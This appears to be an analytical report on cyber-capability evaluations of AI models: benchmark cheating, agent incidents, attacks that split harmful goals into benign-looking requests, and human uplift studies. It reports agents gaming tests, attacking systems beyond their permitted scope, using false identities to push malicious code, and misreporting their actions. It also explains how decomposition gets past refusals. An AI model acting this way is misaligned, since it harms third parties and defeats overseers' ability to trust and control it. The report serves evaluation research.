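AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. It is hard to apply in cyber tests, because the task itself is to get into a system by a route its owner didn't intend. Some agents may also misunderstand which systems they are allowed to attack.

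In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model reviewed the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
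| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, a rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the three OpenAI models are too close to rank, but GPT-5.4 almost certainly cheated more often than Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks a model's training matters more.

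Without being prompted to cheat, the agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test (including the ones they were running on), and probed the scoring software for the answer.

These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating raised scores. AISI treats them as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. It reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. By contrast, AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

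Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning revealed the cheating only sometimes. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

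### Fixing the benchmark or instructing the agent

Evaluators can try to remove the opportunity to cheat. To test how much opportunity there is, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent audits a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for weaknesses, and tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the work. It may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

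BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, mostly for software engineering, web browsing and other computer use. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. On one well-known programming benchmark, a nine-line file made the testing software report that every test had passed. The most damaging flaws were in benchmarks where the agent and the scoring software shared an environment, or where the scorer relied on output that the agent could alter.

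The audit shows what a determined cheat could do rather than what models do in ordinary runs. But Wang, Li and colleagues also cite a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on the same programming benchmark. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history. Those answers account for about 20 percentage points of its score, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

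None of the ten is mainly a test of hacking. In cyber benchmarks, a secret flag on a separate machine is harder to fake than a test result, but the agents being tested are good at breaking into computers and may be able to break into the scoring system too.

Repairs work well only if the basic design is sound. After one round of patches, almost all the original tricks stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repairs on those four brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The researchers conclude that a benchmark that runs the agent and the scorer in the same process needs a different design.

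An easier approach is to tell the agent not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested this on 22 models from seven providers, using 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench. Each model was tested with no rule against cheating, with a general rule, and with a stern rule that listed the prohibited behaviour and warned of consequences. The researchers concluded that such instructions are "effective but insufficient". This fits AISI's results, where agents broke explicit task rules. A list of prohibitions also omits any shortcuts that its writers didn't anticipate.

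Rules are still worth including, since they take almost no effort to add and make it easier to judge afterwards whether an action was cheating. But they also change how the task is framed. If one model is tested with a stern rule and another without it, the difference in their scores may come from the rule.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder describes the break-in as an attempt to obtain a benchmark solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

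OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. Based on retrospective tests, it believed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is somewhat reassuring about the public product, but evaluators deliberately turn those safeguards off when they measure capability.

AISI had its own incident in the last week of July, when Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers all 122 runs of the exercise, across seven models, and lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence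 of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

The agents had internet access so they could download tools. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, since it hadn't seemed necessary, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

Both incidents undermine the tests' results as well as their safety. A success that depends on help from outside the test system doesn't measure the ability the test was designed for. In AISI's case, one agent also left public messages, accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were no longer independent, and several successes could be copies of a single one. Neither the formula for repeated attempts nor an ordinary confidence interval therefore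 applies to them.

Difficult or impossible tasks seem to encourage this behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. In an earlier AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. But faulty tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, because some of the agents in July went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

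OpenAI has since tested for this directly by adding honeypots, decoy targets that an agent has no permission to attack, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's first report, and in 48% according to its launch announcement for Astra two days later. Astra never targeted them. OpenAI later cautioned in Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

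AISI is adding network controls to its ranges, along with live monitoring that can block an action and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. The updated ExploitGym keeps agents offline and stops them installing software during a run. These measures make cheating and escape harder, but they may also lower scores by denying agents the tools and documentation that a real attacker could get online.

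Evaluators also can't always check that every task is solvable. Wang and colleagues have no working exploit for many of ExploitGym's tasks, and AISI didn't know whether Zero Energy, its hardest range, could be completed when it first ran the test there. To find a strong model's limits, evaluators have to set it problems that may have no solution, and runs on those problems most need secure containment.

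## Experiments on harmful goals split into harmless-looking requests

ExploitGym's instructions stated the goal openly, which made GPT-5.5's attempts easy for filters to block. An attacker can instead split a harmful goal into separate requests that each look benign, which is called decomposed misuse. Several experiments since 2024 have found that models refuse much less often when a task is split this way. It is harder to tell how much an attacker gains, because that depends on what the attacker could have done without the guarded model.

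### Why harmless answers can add up to harm

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) calls a safeguard "stateless" if it decides from the current request alone. Such a safeguard is enough in principle when the attacker asks for the harmful thing directly, because it can refuse that request and serve the rest. It fails when the harm comes from combining several requests.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on split requests, describes a safeguard as a rule that divides all possible text into permissible and impermissible, and lets through only the permissible part. It argues that a user can question the model in several independent conversations, get a permissible answer in each, and combine the answers into something impermissible. The rule has classified every answer correctly, so a more accurate filter wouldn't help. A model can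 therefore pass every safety test that checks requests one at a time and still help someone do harm.

However, the argument holds only if the attacker knows how the pieces fit together, or learns it from the model, and if the pieces include something the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. It also proves only that harm can get through, not how often this happens or how much it helps the attacker.

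A second paper moves towards measuring this. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, compare what an attacker knows before and after questioning a guarded model. Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p beforehand and q afterwards. They define the leakage as

q × log(q / p).

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker is still almost certain to choose a wrong answer.

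In these experiments, small open models played the attacker and questioned larger guarded models. The test had 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (335 on cybersecurity), all of which would have set off a filter if asked directly. Filters checked the attacker's questions and the larger models' answers, but the small models still became more confident in the correct options and corrected some of their earlier mistakes.

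The same paper analyzes the tradeoff between guaranteeing protection against this and giving useful answers. If a safeguard limits the leakage from any single answer to ε, the limit for k separate answers is kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. When that term is zero, the limit for a hundred answers is a hundred times the limit for one. The developer could reduce the total by making each answer less informative, but people with legitimate questions on the same subject would also learn less.

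Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to one in data privacy. Organisations used to assume that removing names from a dataset made it anonymous, until researchers identified people by combining it with other data, even though each release had seemed safe on its own.

### Different models for different parts

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker with access to a leading model that is very capable but refuses harmful requests, and a weaker model that complies with them but often lacks the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks have one part that is difficult but harmless and another that is harmful but easy, so the attacker can give the difficult part to the leading model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

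With a second model available, only the difficult part of the task has to look harmless to the guarded model, rather than every part. Jones and colleagues, who published the final version of the paper in 2025, conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

Evaluators can test the strong and weak models separately and find nothing wrong, because the strong model refuses the harmful task and the weak one fails at it. Releasing a new model can also change the risk from models already available, so Jones and colleagues argue that developers should keep reassessing a model after its release.

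They tested the idea on writing code with deliberate vulnerabilities, which an attacker might try to slip into a software project. Their dataset has 100 programming questions, each paired with three possible vulnerabilities, for a total of 300 tasks. An attempt succeeds if the program works and contains the specified vulnerability. GPT-4 judged both, because having experts check 12,000 outputs would have been too expensive.

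### Misuse uplift and the choice of baseline

In this experiment, the weak model is the other help available to the attacker, so misuse uplift is a simple difference:

misuse uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate of the weak model alone.

The table shows this for the vulnerable-code tasks, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the guarded model. "Alone" means the weak model received the whole task in one prompt.

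| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Misuse uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% | 40.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

Llama 2 70B gained 40.7 points from Opus, while Mixtral gained 6.0. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks alone, and it used Opus's help less effectively. Its gain could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is nearly four points. The same guarded model can therefore look like a serious risk or almost no risk, depending on which weak model evaluators pair it with.

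The large gains came from combining two models, not from splitting the task alone. When Llama 2 70B did both parts of the split task, it succeeded 3.3% of the time, hardly better than with the whole task. Mistral and Mixtral did worse when the task was split. Opus never succeeded alone, whether or not the task was split.

The 40.7-point uplift is misleading as a headline figure because a real attacker would choose the best weak model available. Of the five weak models, Mixtral scored highest alone, at 25.3%. The best combination, Mistral 7B with Opus, reached 49.7%, so the uplift for an attacker who could download any of the five was 24.4 points. The baseline should also include other guarded models. Mistral 7B reached 42.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, so Opus added only 7.7 points for an attacker who already had Haiku.

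These models came out in 2023 and early 2024, and today's open models are far stronger. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) gives some idea of the current baseline in cybersecurity. Zabihi and Pelaseyed, who work for the company Superagent Technologies, tested open models alongside modified versions whose publishers say they have removed the refusals. On 120 of CyberGym's crash-triggering tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on 22 and a modified version of it succeeded on 36.

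The modified versions weren't consistently better. The two GLM versions tied on CVE-Bench, and a modified DeepSeek model showed no clear advantage over the original on either benchmark. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also couldn't show that GLM's extra successes came from fewer refusals. But an attacker who downloads the modified GLM starts with a 30% success rate on this set of tasks, and any help from a guarded model has to be measured against that baseline. The study didn't add a guarded model, so it measures only the baseline, not how much a guarded model would help.

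### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

An uplift test needs tasks that the weak model can't do alone, so that the guarded model has something to add, and that the guarded model refuses when asked directly, so that the attacker has a reason to split them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) object in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that existing safety tests usually fail one of these requirements. They also criticise the earlier work by Jones and colleagues because newer guarded models didn't refuse its example hacking tasks.

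Their own benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, accepts a question only if it meets three criteria:

- Weak models without safeguards can't answer it.
- Strong models with safeguards refuse it.
- Strong models that are willing to answer can do so.

The third criterion excludes questions that are impossible to answer. Only about 1% of the questions the researchers generated passed all the filters, leaving 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. All are multiple-choice, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it. The answer key could therefore contain errors that the models share.

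OpenAI's GPT-5 refused nearly all of the 50 biology questions when asked them directly, so it answered 1.3% correctly. When a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split the questions into parts and used GPT-5's replies to choose an answer, the score rose to between 45.3% and 50.6%, depending on the version of the method.

The 1.3% measures how well GPT-5's refusals worked, but it is the wrong baseline for uplift because an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. The weak model alone scored close to chance, which would be 25% with four options. Measured from that score, the uplift is roughly 20 to 26 points, about half the apparent rise of 44 to 49 points. The uplift is smaller still when measured from the roughly 28% to 33% that Qwen2.5-7B scored by splitting the questions and answering the parts itself.

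GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the separate parts, but the attacker still did considerably better. An evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate on the parts might have thought GPT-5's safeguards were working reasonably well.

The researchers also split questions that the strong model would answer directly, and the results got worse. Splitting therefore helps on the refused questions because it obtains knowledge that the model would not provide if asked directly, rather than because it is a better way to solve problems.

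The uplift shrinks when the attacker has a stronger open model. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% alone to 78% with GPT-5. The larger Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, although it gained 12 points from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison may favour Qwen3-235B, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three that had to agree on the answers. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but its score alone, 34%, was low partly because it refused some questions. An attacker could remove those refusals, so the true uplift is probably smaller.

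The gains were generally smaller on the cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to guarded models refusing such questions much less often. That explains why splitting adds little to asking directly, but not why the combination only slightly outperformed the weak model. There were only 15 questions, each worth almost seven points, so the result is too imprecise to support much of an explanation. The questions also test knowledge of attack methods, and an attacker who chooses the right option may still be unable to carry out the attack.

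### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents that act on computer systems. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with a database, a code platform, file storage and a chat service. The tasks include stealing data, falsifying records and committing financial fraud.

The researchers designed each task to be harmful as a whole, to require several dependent steps, to be divisible into parts that look benign on their own, and to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards. They checked the last condition with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had its refusals removed. When given the whole tasks, the model refused none and completed none.

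Three safety filters, used to check that the parts looked benign, passed about 97% of all 1,522 parts. The filters could still catch some attacks, because a task has six parts on average. If the flagged 3% were spread independently across tasks, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged part (1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 17%).

Seven agents each received every task both as a single request and as a series of parts given one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts, so earlier work carried over only through changes in the simulated systems. An attempt counts as a full success if it passes every check for the task, and as a refusal if the agent declines the whole task or any of its parts.

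| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

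Six of the seven models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the tasks were split. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model with weaker refusals, changed less. The effect on the other six is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in models from three developers.

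The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded less often than those companies' small, older ones, partly because they refused more of the split tasks. The extra refusals could account for up to half of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5-mini, and up to a third of the gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the newer models' failures to overthinking, based on the run records. They ran the larger models only once, but gaps of 20 and 25 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

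DecompBench doesn't properly measure uplift. Subtracting the unguarded Llama's 0% from GPT-5-mini's 68.3% wouldn't measure it either, because Llama got only whole tasks, while GPT-5-mini's score is for split ones. An attacker who can split tasks for a guarded model can also split them for an unguarded one.

Qwen3-Coder-30B is a better baseline, because anyone can download it and it refused hardly any of the split tasks. It scored 32.0%. GPT-5-mini scored about 36 points higher and Opus 5 about 11 points higher. GLM-5.3, which is also open, scored 53.0%, 15 points below GPT-5-mini but above both Sol and Opus 5. The closed models could still help an attacker who gave each part of a task to the model best suited to it, but the researchers didn't test this, since they had one model do all the parts.

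### Why keeping the requests apart matters

DecompBench both divided the tasks and cleared the conversation between the parts. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried to separate the effects of these two changes by giving nine models the same parts of a task in a single prompt, one at a time in a single conversation, or in separate sessions.

The success rate was 18.7% when the parts were in a single prompt, 26% when they were spread across one conversation, and 37.4% when they were in separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were further apart, which fits the explanation that the models recognized the goal less often. The success rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did not rise meaningfully.

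Each rate comes from 360 runs, but the runs cover only two goals, a phishing kit for stealing passwords and a physical weapon. Repeating these goals makes the averages more precise but doesn't show whether the rates would be similar for other goals. A model judged the results. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist, so some successes would still have left the attacker with a lot to do.

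Splitting a task can also make models more cautious if they can still see its purpose. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 75 real questions from a security forum, ranging from benign to high-risk. The models complied in 74.2% of cases when asked directly, but in only 57.2% when a dialogue worked through the task in stages with the original request still visible. Six of the eight models became less compliant.

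The earlier dialogue seems to have prompted many of the new refusals. Of the 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 referred to it, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. But compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200.

This result is consistent with DecompBench because Yang and colleagues kept the goal visible, while the agents in DecompBench were never shown it in the split setting. Together, the results suggest that splitting a task helps an attacker mainly by hiding the goal. A safeguard with access to the whole sequence might regain much of the effectiveness it loses when a task is split, but this requires monitoring across sessions, and an attacker may use several accounts or models.

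The wording of the separate requests also matters. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (February 2026) compared openly malicious requests with benign-looking ones for steps of the same crimes, and found that every model gave more useful answers to the benign-looking versions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's average score for how actionable its answers were rose from 1.25 to 2.03.

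### How far the results apply to exploitation

These experiments are good evidence that refusals on whole tasks don't carry over to the same tasks when split. They are much weaker evidence that splitting would help someone develop an exploit, because none of them verified a working exploit.

| Experiment | What the attacker has to produce | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, vulnerable code | A working program with a deliberate flaw | GPT-4 read the code |
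| Brown and colleagues | The right option in a multiple-choice question | Agreement with three strong models |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | Changes in a simulated company's systems | Automatic checks, some with a model as judge |
| Isak and Dressman | At least half the components of a harmful product | A model applied a checklist |
| Yang and colleagues | A reply that gives the requested help | The researchers classified the reply |

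Jones and colleagues come closest to testing exploitation in a second experiment, which asked for 130 hacking scripts, some of them meant to exploit a stated flaw. Mixtral succeeded on 10.8% of the tasks alone and 21.5% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the scripts by reading them, and nobody ran them against a target, so a script that only looked convincing could count as a success, whereas in ExploitGym it would not capture a flag.

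Two other benchmarks cover malicious or vulnerable code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes MOCHA, which splits requests for 13 kinds of malware across a conversation. One model's rejection rate was up to 54 percentage points lower for the split requests than for other requests, but MOCHA doesn't test whether the resulting malware works. Isak and Dressman describe MOSAIC-Bench, where coding agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases when given the work as a series of ordinary-looking engineering tickets. This supports the older vulnerable-code result, but putting a flaw into new software is usually much easier than exploiting one in software that other people have tried to secure.

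DecompBench has little to do with exploitation either. Only 5 of the 101 templates behind its tasks concern attacks on code or the software supply chain. Nearly half of the tasks involve falsified records or financial crime, and these mostly require an agent to misuse systems it can already operate.

Its grading is less of a concern. Three-quarters of the checks follow fixed rules, such as whether a particular row has appeared in a database. The rest, about one per task on average, rely at least partly on GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150. Mistakes at that rate could shift a success rate by several points, but they can't explain a rise from 0% to 68%.

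The remaining failures matter more for exploitation. Between 67.9% and 97.2% of the split tasks that didn't fully succeed involved no refusal, and Kothamasu and colleagues count these as failures of ability. Agents sent badly formed commands, lost information between parts or produced unconvincing forgeries. The category includes every failure without an explicit refusal, so it would also include an agent that quietly held back. Still, most of the failures seem to be real mistakes, and they happened on fairly ordinary office and database work, which is much easier than exploit development. GPT-5.5 failed most of ExploitGym's tasks even with its filters off, so refusals usually weren't the reason it failed.

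Splitting a task might also make it easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 23.9% of DecompBench's whole tasks and succeeded on 15.7% of all of them. If it had done equally well on the tasks it refused, it would have reached about 21%. It scored 32.0% on the split versions, and the additional 11 points probably came from having less to plan and remember at once. In contrast, Brown and colleagues found that splitting lowered scores on questions that models were willing to answer. Agents doing long tasks may benefit more from splitting than models answering questions, because they have more opportunities to lose track of what they are doing.

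Exploit development may also be harder to divide usefully. The approach that Jones and colleagues tested depends on the difficult part looking harmless. Some of the work resembles ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code or finding out why a program crashes. But on ExploitBench, most models got stuck at escaping the browser's sandbox, which people have few innocent reasons to do. If the hardest step is also the most suspicious, a guarded model can refuse it and a weak model can't do it, so an attacker would gain much less from splitting the work than the results on office systems suggest.

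## Attackers who do part of the work themselves

An attacker may divide a task for reasons unrelated to refusals. An autonomous agent has to plan the attack, carry out every step and notice its own mistakes, and it can fail because it is bad at one of these. A person using the same model can do the planning, check each result and ask again when something is wrong. An agent's end-to-end success rate can therefore understate how much the model helps an attacker, even if the model has no safeguards. The size of the gap depends on the person, and some people's involvement makes the attack less likely to succeed.

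### How checking and retrying change the odds

Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If any failure ends the attack, an agent working alone will finish with probability

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

Now suppose a person checks the result of each step and lets the model try up to three times. All three tries fail with probability 0.2^3 = 0.008, so each step succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds with probability

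0.992^10 ≈ 0.92.

The model is equally capable in both cases, but an evaluator who tested only the agent would report 11%. The model might do better than 80% on the separate steps because the parts of a task are simpler than the whole, as Kothamasu and colleagues point out.

The 92% holds only if the tries are independent and the person recognises every failure. The table shows the result when either assumption is only partly true.

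| Conditions | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 11% |
| Three tries, both assumptions true | 92% |
| Three tries, but the person misses half of the failures and carries on | 30% |
| Three tries, but half of the failures are on steps the model can never do | 34% |

Both assumptions often fail in practice. The tries may not be independent, just as when an agent retries on its own, and the person may not notice a failure. A password that doesn't work is an obvious failure, but a wrong account of how a program behaves can look just like a correct one. Retrying can also be risky on the victim's network, where a failed try may alert someone and prevent further tries. On the attacker's own copy of the software, a failed try uses only time and tokens.

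A person can also take over a step that the model can't do. Suppose the model succeeds at nine of the ten steps 95% of the time and at the other only 5% of the time. It finishes about 3% of attacks alone and about 63% with someone who can reliably do the hard step. A benchmark can reveal this difference if it gives partial credit for individual steps, but not if it only scores whole attacks.

Booz Allen, a consultancy, found that only one of the 18 models it tested could carry out a full attack. It argues that models can be dangerous before they reach that point, because a model that can do parts of an intrusion already saves an attacker time and expertise. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

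As agents get better at noticing and retrying their own failed steps, the gap between the two figures should shrink.

### When the person is the weak link

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide work with a model. They held a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, with 17 newly written challenges, and gave 41 of the 95 contestants an assistant that ran on Anthropic's models.

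Most of the 41 contestants had expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, people usually ran it at once and sent back the output, typically within 23 seconds. They almost never rejected a suggestion after reviewing it. The person who wrote the challenges examined some of the records and thought these contestants were doing little more than passing text between the model and the computer. They contributed hardly any of the planning and checking that the calculation assumes.

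Retrying didn't help much either. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the same full challenge, and this worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general. They usually stayed in one conversation, so earlier failures remained in the model's context and the tries weren't independent. The comparison is a little unfair because people probably did this on the challenges they found hardest. Contestants with more experience using AI for security work succeeded 62% of the time.

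Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to autonomous agents, using the same three models in four scaffolds. The best agent's score would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100, with up to three attempts at each challenge. People had the higher success rate only in reverse engineering.

The agent therefore scored higher than many of these contestants did with the model's help. Most were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest, so they may resemble novice attackers more than professionals. The RAND trial for AISI had a similar result. Nearly all the participants failed the harder exercises, which Claude Code later solved. According to Sperisen and colleagues, a person intervened only when processes hung. However, Claude Code used newer models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing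 the person and how much from the better models. The university contest separates these effects at least roughly, because everyone had the same models.

Skilled people seem to add to what an agent can do alone. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, most of the penetration testers who had an agent made a finding on internal systems that the agent never reached alone. When AISI searched its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes, the methods that took more human effort also gave more conclusive results. However, this wasn't a controlled comparison, and people who put more effort into a method may simply have used it better.

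An end-to-end score is therefore most likely to understate the danger from attackers who can spot the model's mistakes. A novice who can't spot them may do better by giving the model the whole task.

### Studies with novices

Early evidence that models help novice attackers was weak. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers gave people one attack exercise with only the internet to help them, then a different exercise with a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). There was no significant effect for experts either (p = 0.75). Everyone used the model second, so practice could explain some of the increase.

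*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che and colleagues, deals more directly with split tasks. A script kiddie is a low-skill attacker who relies on other people's code. The researchers devised eight attack tasks that such a person might realistically try, and divided each into substeps that experts confirmed were feasible. They then asked ten models from four families to write the code one step at a time. The models rarely refused, although they recognised safety concerns when tested for this separately. Most produced functionally complete code. The code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was closest to ready for use.

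In the second part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The effect is statistically significant, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain.

A companion analysis estimated the effect separately for each task and combined the eight results. It measured the effect as the probability that a randomly chosen participant with the code would get further than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 would mean no effect. The estimate was 0.59 (interval 0.46 to 0.72), which is not statistically significant. Che and colleagues plausibly attribute this to having only eight tasks. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight, and if the code made no difference, a result at least that good would happen by chance about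 3.5% of the time (9 in 256). So the code probably helped at least a little.

The weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who did tasks under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by how they did without the code, some of those at the bottom were just unlucky and would have improved anyway.

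The study may overstate how much a real novice would gain, because the researchers had already worked out the steps. It may also understate the help available now, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants received code, while a current agent could write, run and fix the code itself. Getting 0.88 of a step further also may not help an attacker, since many attacks gain nothing until the last step succeeds.

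In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. They call this "onboarding" uplift, and think it came from a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. In the invented example above, help raised the success rate equally at all ten steps. If real help is instead concentrated at the start, average progress can rise a good deal while the number of completed attacks hardly changes, which is roughly what the trial found. Novices who finished an exercise were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither result was statistically significant.

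These studies are hard to combine because each used its own tasks and measured progress differently. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, lists shared libraries of standard tasks among the solutions now emerging.

### Why skilled attackers may gain little

In the opposite case, an expert who succeeds at each step of the ten-step attack 99% of the time without AI would already complete about 90% of attacks, so even a perfect assistant could add only about ten percentage points. A novice who succeeds at each step half the time would complete about one attack in a thousand, and would gain about 92 points from help that raised the success rate of every step to 99.2%. Misuse uplift therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

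Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, found this pattern in reverse engineering. They recruited 24 novices and 24 experts, gave each two programs to analyse, and provided AI features for one of the two, chosen at random. With AI, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to the experts' level, while the experts' performance hardly changed. The AI helped people recognise standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast, but it also hallucinated and sometimes misled experts who were looking for vulnerabilities.

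The novices weren't complete beginners, since the researchers looked for people who had already used language models for this kind of work. Participants could only read the code, not run it. The researchers recruited them in 2024 and 2025, and a current model might help an expert more.

Results from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, fit this pattern less well. SecurityBrief US reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. Mid-level teams gained most, especially on medium-difficulty tasks. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells training in how to use AI safely and well, but people with little experience in the university contest also got stuck in similar loops.

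The setting may explain the disagreement. In the reverse-engineering study, the AI features were built into the tool and performed set jobs, such as summarising a function, so a novice didn't have to know what to ask. In a contest, someone has to direct the model, and people who know the subject are better at that.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI helps several types of attacker. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. In nearly all its scenarios, AI strong enough to saturate current benchmarks gives more uplift than the best AI available at the time. The exception is espionage by the most capable class of attacker, where the two are about equal. These estimates come from modelling rather than observed attacks. A high ratio can also accompany a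 low chance of success. An attacker whose chance rises from 0.1% to 1% has a tenfold uplift but still fails 99% of the time.

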